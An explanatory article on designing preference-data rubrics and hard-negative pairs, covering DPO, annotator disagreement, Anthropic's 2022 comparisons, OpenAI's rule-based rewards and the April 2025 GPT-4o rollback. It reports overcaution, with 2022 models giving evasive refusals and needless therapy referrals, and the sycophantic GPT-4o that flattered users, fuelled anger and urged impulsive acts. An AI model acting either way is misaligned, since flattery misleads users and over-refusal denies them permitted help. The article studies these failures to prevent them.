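# Designing Preference-Data Rubrics and Hard-Negative Pairs for Alignment After Supervised Fine-Tuning

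## What a preference pair teaches a model

Preference data for training AI language models consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one as worse (the rejected answer). Developers use these pairs late in training, once a model can already hold a conversation, to shape how it answers, including whether its facts are right, which requests it refuses, and when it uses a tool. Someone has to decide what "better" means before the pairs can be marked, and find or create rejected answers that are worth learning from.

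A language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the words so far, and repeats that step to produce a whole answer. Lambert (2026) gives newcomers this definition in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. It then has broad knowledge but no particular way of treating a user. Everything they do afterwards to turn it into an assistant is called post-training.

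OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method that most later ones developed from. People wrote example answers to real users' prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

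### Why imitation is not enough

SFT raises the probability of each token in the example answer. Because probabilities sum to one, other outputs must become less likely, but SFT does not specifically target the wrong answer that most resembles the right one. A wrong answer on the same topic and in the same tone shares most of its words with the example, so its probability tends to rise too.

Fine-tuning a model on only the chosen answers can also make the rejected answers more probable. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) shows this with OPT-350M, fine-tuned on the chosen answers from a public set of dialogue comparisons. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, although the rejected answers were left out of training, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. The experiment is old and the model was small even then, but the cause is the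 training objective, which contains no penalty aimed at unwanted answers, and using a bigger model does not change the objective.

Suppose a user left cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks whether it is safe to eat after thorough reheating. The right answer is no, because bacteria in the rice can leave behind a toxin that heat does not destroy. An SFT example shows the model only that answer, while a preference pair can also show it that "yes, as long as it is steaming hot all the way through" is a mistake to avoid. Pairs are also easier to obtain than good examples. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert points out that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

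An annotator is a person who picks the better response in a pair, and a judge model is a model that does the same job. Either can work from a rubric, a set of written criteria with an order of priority. For the rice question, the rubric might put safe advice first, a direct reply second and brevity third. The rubric is based on a behaviour policy, the developer's written rules on how the model should respond to each kind of request. Some developers also break a rubric into propositions, yes/no statements that a grader can check one at a time, such as "the answer tells the user to throw the rice away". The agreement rate is how often two annotators pick the same winner for the same pair. It gives a first sign of whether the criteria are clear, and it can be low without written criteria.

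### From comparisons to scores

A reward model has to turn wins and losses into numbers. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A wins the comparison is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

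The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every answer's score would change nothing, so a reward model learns which answer is better but not whether either is good. If both answers in a pair tell the user to eat the rice, the better-written one still earns credit. The single score also has to reflect everything that swayed the annotator, which on Lambert's list includes honesty, tone, format, length and the interface they were using.

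### Direct preference optimization

Many groups found the RL step hard to run. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), removes both that step and the separate reward model by training the language model directly on the preference pairs.

Their derivation starts from what RL was trying to do: earn a high reward $r$ without drifting far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

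$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

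$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, and $y_r$ is the rejected answer. Each fraction measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. The margin $u$ is the difference between the logarithms of the two fractions, multiplied by $\beta$, and it corresponds to the score lead in Bradley–Terry. A large positive margin makes the loss small.

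With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios, which is a shift of only about 0.1 per token over a 200-token answer. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same margin requires ten times the shift.

### How hard each pair pulls

A training step on one pair pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and it multiplies both pushes by the same weight:

$$w = \sigma(-u)$$

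A pair's weight is the probability that the model, read as a reward model, currently gives to the rejected answer being preferred. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. This includes pairs whose rejected answer the model would never have written, because the margin measures only change since the start. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can cause the model to degenerate.

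The examples below pair the correct reply to the rice question with three different rejected answers. The margins are illustrative values for a point partway through training.

| Rejected answer | Margin $u$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd: rice is a small freshwater fish | 2 | 0.12 |
| Subtly wrong: yes, if it is steaming hot all the way through | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrongly labelled as worse: no, throw it out, reheating does not destroy the toxin | −3 | 0.95 |

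The model easily learns to make the absurd answer less likely, and after that its pair has little effect on training. The subtly wrong answer is a hard negative, meaning that it looks good but fails an important criterion. The model has to learn something about toxins to tell it from the right answer, so its pair keeps affecting training. The correct two-sentence answer was rejected because the annotator preferred a longer version of the same advice, although the rubric would have ranked the short one higher. As other pairs teach the model to favour direct, correct advice, this mislabelled pair increasingly conflicts with what the model has learned, and its weight climbs towards 1, which is why mislabelled pairs end up with the strongest effect on training.

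Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how swapped preference labels affect DPO. They took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, swapped the labels on a random share of them, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. The DPO model won 45.9% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels when a tenth of the labels were swapped, 41.7% with a fifth and 34.5% with three tenths, where 50% would be parity.

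A heavy weight doesn't distinguish a hard pair from a wrong one, so discarding every pair the model contradicts would remove sound pairs too. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin to sort pairs softly into clean, flipped and tied, then reinforces, reverses or damps them respectively. Luo and colleagues instead lower the weight of suspect pairs. In Luo's test, both methods beat plain DPO on noisy labels, though more by limiting the damage from errors than by finding them. Luo's version flagged about 30% of the swapped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the sound ones. Part of the limit is mathematical. Luo and colleagues prove that when the true score lead is 1 and the prior chance of a swap is 50%, any method of judging from a single label whether it was swapped will be wrong at least 27% of the time (100% minus the 73% above). Training methods can't replace the extra labels or clearer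 criteria that close calls need.

Hard pairs are not mostly labeling mistakes. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a dataset. The model improved only marginally, when it should have improved a great deal if most of those labels had been wrong. The same work found that larger models could benefit from more of the difficult pairs, though the models it tested did best without the hardest ones. A hard pair therefore keeps influencing training regardless, but whether the model learns anything useful from it depends on whether it is able to learn the distinction.

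The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so both answers can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert shows a real run on a 1-billion-parameter model in which the chosen answer's probability drifted down while the gap widened. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the lost probability can move to answers outside the dataset, which no annotator has looked at.

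### Whatever differs, the model learns

A pair's quality gap is how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. It is a property of the two answers, unlike the margin, which describes the model's current state. Small gaps are common. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, and in a second, smaller dataset, have ratings less than one point apart.

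A wide gap doesn't guarantee a useful lesson, though. Suppose the chosen answer about the rice was a long bulleted list and the rejected one was a single line. The pair then rewards safe advice, length and bullet points together, and the label doesn't show which of them made the answer win. Over thousands of pairs built the same way, length becomes a shortcut feature, a trait that predicts the label without being what the label is meant to reward. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard for a dataset: guessing the winner from any such trait alone should be no more accurate than a coin toss.

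The best direct evidence that this matters comes from *DCRM* (2025), which studied several common preference datasets. It compared how chosen answers differ from rejected ones in the training pairs with how a model's answers after training differ from its answers before. The two distributions of differences were similar, and the model learned features in proportion to their presence in the data. This held for features irrelevant to the task as well as for relevant ones. The irrelevant features matched slightly more closely, with a distance of 0.13 against 0.21 for the relevant ones, where 0 is identical.

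A model trained on preference pairs learns whatever regularly differs between the chosen and rejected answers, whether or not the difference was intended. Absurd rejected answers are therefore less useful, because almost any trait distinguishes them from good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a dataset full of them may teach coarse habits of refusal or format without improving truthfulness in subtle cases.

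The regularity can also appear only within one slice, a group of prompts of one kind, such as factual, safety or tool-use prompts. If the chosen answer to every safety prompt is a refusal, then refusing separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones in that slice. The model may then start refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including the rice question, which is about a toxin. Refusing a request that the model should meet under the behaviour policy is an over-refusal.

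### Where pairs stand in 2026

Preference pairs are no longer central to training the strongest models. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that open recipes in 2024 used SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. From 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, large-scale RL of that kind became the main part of training, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Where no program can check an answer, developers can have a judge model score it against a rubric and use the score as the reward, which requires written criteria just as preference pairs do.

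In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that most leading recipes have dropped DPO and now use preferences through a reward model in the RL stage. Other recipes still use DPO. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, and thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Curci and colleagues give three reasons to keep it: it costs less than RL, it works where answers can't be checked automatically, and it gives RL a better starting point than SFT alone. Timbers suspects that the retreat is partly due to fashion. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional stage of RL against human-preference rewards, and he notes that its developers reported very large gains from it.

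## Labels without written criteria: Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and the 2025 GPT-4o update

A preference label records which answer someone preferred, but usually not why. This matters when annotators have different ideas of "better", or when their idea differs from the developer's. In 2022 Anthropic asked hired annotators to choose the more "helpful" answer and largely let them decide what that meant. In 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

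### Anthropic's 2022 comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) chatted with Anthropic's models. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

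The crowdworkers' instructions came in a pop-up that gave the basic task, and the helpfulness version linked to a longer page with worked examples. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic called a reply of $317 terrible, because the model had no internet access to look up the price. It called a reply that admitted this good, and one that also offered a rough estimate better. The page didn't give an order of priority for judging replies. It said that helping could mean empathy for someone with a personal problem and a concise reply for someone with a practical one, and it asked crowdworkers to use their overall judgement.

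Bai and colleagues deliberately did not "define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, because their aim was to test training methods. They also expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are easy to draw out but hard to formalise, and they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. So they selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and conversation, and did not check whether the workers' choices matched anyone else's. But the crowd was small, and about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when Anthropic drew up its list of preferred workers.

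Bai and colleagues later checked their own labels against the crowdworkers' on about 320 comparisons. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor relative to similar projects, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. The guidance on honesty also had limited effect. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, which are among the easiest falsehoods to expose.

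Models trained on this data became evasive. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Some of this evasiveness remained in the published samples. In one, a user asked whether to take their mother's side over their girlfriend's, and the model replied that it was just an AI assistant that provides factual answers.

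Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. A reply like "I can't answer that" is almost perfectly harmless, so a model can earn a high score just by recognising a dangerous-sounding request and refusing it, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply and continued from it, so conversations became more harmful and the data contained few examples of a good answer late in a hostile conversation. Some crowdworkers also got confused about which reply to pick. The researchers had hoped for a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in RL partly solved the problem.

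In *Constitutional AI*, published that December, Anthropic explained more bluntly that its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. For the tests in that paper, it told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. According to the paper, this tie-breaking rule is why the model trained only on helpfulness data and the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did not differ more in their harmlessness scores.

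### What 63% agreement implies

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with the same probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and, for annotators who do better than chance,

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% means each annotator is right about 84% of the time. At 63%, each is right about 76% of the time, so about one label in four is wrong. Error rates around that level clearly weakened DPO in Luo's experiment with swapped labels. If the assumptions hold, the remedy is to buy more labels, because a majority vote of three annotators who are each right 76% of the time is right about 85% of the time.

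The assumptions are generous, though, because Anthropic's figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, who may not be equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time. The sample was also small enough that chance alone could move the agreement rate by about five percentage points either way.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. If 26% of the pairs are obvious and annotators toss a coin on the rest, they agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others, which again comes to 63%. But each annotator is now right only 63% of the time, and extra votes on the hard pairs add no information. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it had crowdworkers review each other's choices. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting annotators by agreement would have favoured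 those who kept to easy subjects.

Shared mistakes are worse, because they raise agreement. If every annotator prefers the same confident but false answer, agreement on that pair is 100% and accuracy is zero. Some pairs have no right answer, so annotators can disagree without either being mistaken. If 76% of annotators like short answers and 24% like long ones, two annotators chosen at random will agree about 63% of the time on a pair that differs only in length.

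So the 63% alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement was error. One result suggests that a good part of it was individual noise. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training averaged out some of their individual slips.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

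A thumbs-up in ChatGPT rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it also leaves out the reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers during RL with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published behaviour policy. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model. The April update added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

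Adding a signal can change behaviour even when the old signal stays the same. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.37. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and RL starts making flattery more likely.

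The 2025 GPT-4o update combined several changes, including in how it used user feedback (thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings), memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) once combined. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company did not publish a comparison without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings contributed.

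OpenAI said the resulting model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's checks before launch missed this. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none that governed the launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the model. These tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favour a model that has learned to please users.

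Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the user data, and later called this "the wrong call". Accounts conflict on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that it had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. If this second-hand account is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before launch, but the company gave the metrics more weight.

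The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Fortune (2025) reports that users posted many examples of the model's overeager tone on social media. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

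In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. In its longer account, it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These commitments mostly concern catching a bad model rather than defining what a thumbs-up means. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out, but users aren't applying it when they click a thumb.

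Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the advances of GPT-5, released that August. In preliminary measurements on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less often for paid users.

### How labels without reasons go wrong

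Annotators may interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that it can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each person can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires asking annotators what they took the word to mean or looking for systematic differences between groups.

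In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Even after leaving out cases where all the annotators saw at most a slight difference, they found disagreement about the winner in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting came up in 20% and 32%, and a prompt with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. Factual errors and broken outputs, which careful annotators might be expected to catch, played a part in only 14% and 24%.

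One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53. Annotators could choose between them using a single line in a rubric on how long an answer to a casual question should be. Without that line, each annotator decides by personal taste, and the resulting labels reflect a mixture of tastes.

When the quality that matters is hard to judge, people also rely on cues that are easier to see, such as confidence. Anthropic's 2022 reward model got 86% of a separate set of test comparisons right, but in all three of its confident mistakes, it scored a polished, subtly wrong answer above an honest "I don't know." In the worst of them, the polished answer explained US presidential elections and said there are 270 electors. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The researchers had written that answer by hand,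 so the reward model's training data contained little like it, but it is a good example of a hard negative.

Agreement with the user is another cue. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the preferred answer from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and more truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

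Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with each one, picking the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the truthful answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When the researchers put an explicit criterion, a one-sentence request for truthful answers, before the conversation being scored, the reward model selected truthful answers more often.

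Newer work suggests that annotators favor agreement less than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often annotators preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Who the annotators are, and what they think they are being asked, therefore seems to matter more than any universal preference for flattery.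 The study trained no models on these labels, so it can't rule out that a model would learn to agree with correct users and then agree with mistaken ones too.

Written criteria don't solve this if they are equally vague. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team picked 20 values likely to cause trouble and trained small Llama models using a judge model that applied the rubrics. Models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards its opposite. The effect was modest but went in the same direction for all 20 values.

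A single label also merges largely unrelated qualities. Suppose one answer to the question about leftover rice is correct but curt, and the other is warm but tells the user to eat it. An annotator who prefers the warm answer may have valued kindness over accuracy, or may not have known about the toxin. The label doesn't show which, although the first problem calls for a clearer order of priority and the second for a better-informed annotator. Anthropic had good reason to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. But its helpfulness label still combined accuracy, tone and length.

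Finally, a forced choice doesn't record how sure the annotator was. Anthropic's crowdworkers could indicate the strength of a preference, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Majority voting has a similar effect, since a three-to-one split among four annotators is recorded as a plain win. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models then favour one answer about as strongly on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs where they agree. Skywork, a strong reward model at the time, assigned its higher-scored answer an average 76% chance of winning even on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, compared with 84% on clear-cut pairs.

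Annotators may sometimes have no preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. On prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of repeat ratings differed by more than 30 points.

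These errors don't cancel out. The less consistent annotators rated material about 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering them out reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. Whether filtering produces a better reward model is still unknown.

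### When disagreement is information

Loose instructions can bring in judgements that nobody at the company thought to ask for, whereas a rubric covers only the failures its writers foresaw. Anthropic's noisy data still trained an assistant whose replies crowdworkers preferred to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. In the GPT-4o case, the public noticed within days a problem that the fixed evaluations had missed. Those complaints were unprompted and followed no rubric, but unlike the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they included reasons.

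How to treat disagreement depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to look at. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision counts because they represent the people affected, whether or not it is correct. The table applies these roles to four questions and separates the two kinds of evidence.

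| Role of the label | Example question | What disagreement means | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits our behaviour policy better? | Someone misread the policy, or the policy is unclear | Compare with the developer's own labels, and clarify the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this rice safe to eat after reheating? | Someone is wrong | Use qualified annotators and combine their votes |
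| Evidence about a community's views | Would people find this joke offensive? | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | Should the assistant take sides in this political dispute? | People want different things | Draw a representative sample and settle it by a fair rule |

In the first two rows, disagreement is mostly noise with respect to the answer, and calculations based on agreement rates are a fair guide as long as annotators don't share a blind spot. In the last two rows, disagreement is part of what the labels were meant to capture, and a developer loses that information by discarding annotators for disagreeing or by recording a 60–40 split only as a win.

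Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following work as extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators for agreement with them. He classes Anthropic's data from the same year as evidence, because the crowdworkers were supposed to use their own judgement. But Anthropic's researchers also discussed difficult cases with the crowdworkers in a Slack channel, which made the evidence less independent. When instructions are vague, each annotator has to guess which role they are meant to play. Some apply what they take to be company policy, some their own standards and some those of the public, so the labels mix all three and measure none of them well. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement between annotators is so often low.

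ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fit only one of these roles. Users are not applying OpenAI's policy, and those who rate answers are not a representative sample, so their ratings do not set a standard for anyone else. The ratings are good evidence of whether those users liked an answer. They become a problem when a developer weighs them against accuracy, because a user who likes an answer may be unable to judge whether it is accurate.

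Coyne recommends annotating each quality separately, with qualified people judging medication doses, the developer judging tone by its own preferences, and a representative group judging political controversies. This costs more, and he acknowledges that it doesn't settle how much each quality should count when they conflict. OpenAI already had several separate reward signals when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and it attributed the update's problems to the balance between them.

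## Turning a safety policy into a rubric: OpenAI's rule-based rewards

When OpenAI had annotators rank answers to users talking about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* to explain why they changed their method. A developer may notice such a gap in its instructions only after training a model on the labels, and then has to relabel the data or collect more.

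In Coyne's terms, OpenAI wanted these labels to extend its judgement, so it had to write that judgement down in enough detail for someone else to apply it. Mu and colleagues did this by splitting a safety policy into yes/no propositions. A judge model checks each proposition, and a formula turns its answers into a reward for RL.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had already judged answers one rule at a time to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow had 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". An annotator received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it had. DeepMind used these records to train a reward model that takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. A second reward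 model, trained on ordinary preference comparisons, rewarded helpfulness. After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations with an untrained version of the chatbot. In half of them, the annotator tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule, and in the other half, a general rule against harmful statements. Two annotators then re-rated each conversation against each rule. They agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than on whether it had said anything harmful (0.37).

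The specific rules also improved the reward model. DeepMind trained two classifiers on the same labels. One took the text of each rule as input, and the other learned only to predict "safe" or "unsafe". Given one rule-breaking conversation and one clean one, the first classifier gave the rule-breaking one the higher risk score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the second. With half the training data, the first classifier still scored 81%.

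A list of rules can miss harms, though. At least 19 of the conversations attacking the general rule turned up some that no specific rule covered. Sparrow also remained weak on a few rules, including those on medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that many of the people choosing the preferred answers had never worked with the rules and may have rewarded answers that broke them.

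According to Mu and colleagues, Sparrow needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. OpenAI kept the rule-by-rule approach but used a judge model for most of the annotation.

### One request, from policy to class

OpenAI's method starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and the behaviour policy assigns each category a response type. Mu and colleagues used a simplified content policy with four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. They used three response types:

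- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
- **Soft refusal:** a more careful reply for sensitive situations, which acknowledges how the user feels but declines to give, for example, methods of self-harm.
- **Comply:** a full and helpful answer.

Each area includes categories of safe requests, such as translating, classifying or summarising text about a harmful subject. Without them, a model could satisfy the policy by refusing every request about the subject.

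Suppose a user asks how to end their life. The request belongs to the self-harm area and to the category of requests for instructions, so the response type is a soft refusal. A request for a story whose main character dies by suicide belongs to a different category, and the model should write the story.

To judge an answer, Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions, including that the answer contains an apology, criticises the user's values, or provides resources such as links. The judge model answers yes or no to each, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes its score for that proposition, from 0 to 1. The researchers had noticed that models are more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating an answer against a whole policy.

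Rules then combine the propositions into five classes, which are the same for every response type. What earns an answer its class depends on the type. For a soft refusal, the classes work roughly like this:

| Class | An answer that belongs there |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Apologises with empathy, gently encourages professional help, and doesn't prescribe solutions, list resources or press the user to act |
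| Minimum acceptable style | Behaves as it should, with some flaws of style |
| Unacceptable | Judges, insults or threatens the user |
| Illogical | Changes the subject to pizza |
| Disallowed | Describes a method |

Mu and colleagues show how three of their models answered this request. The model trained only on helpfulness data gave a kind answer that suggested a professional, but the researchers marked it "less good" because it included the number of a US-specific hotline. They also marked down the answer from the model trained on human safety labels, because it suggested talking to someone but didn't mention a professional. The model trained with rule-based rewards gave an answer they called ideal. It offered sympathy, suggested a mental health professional and declined the request.

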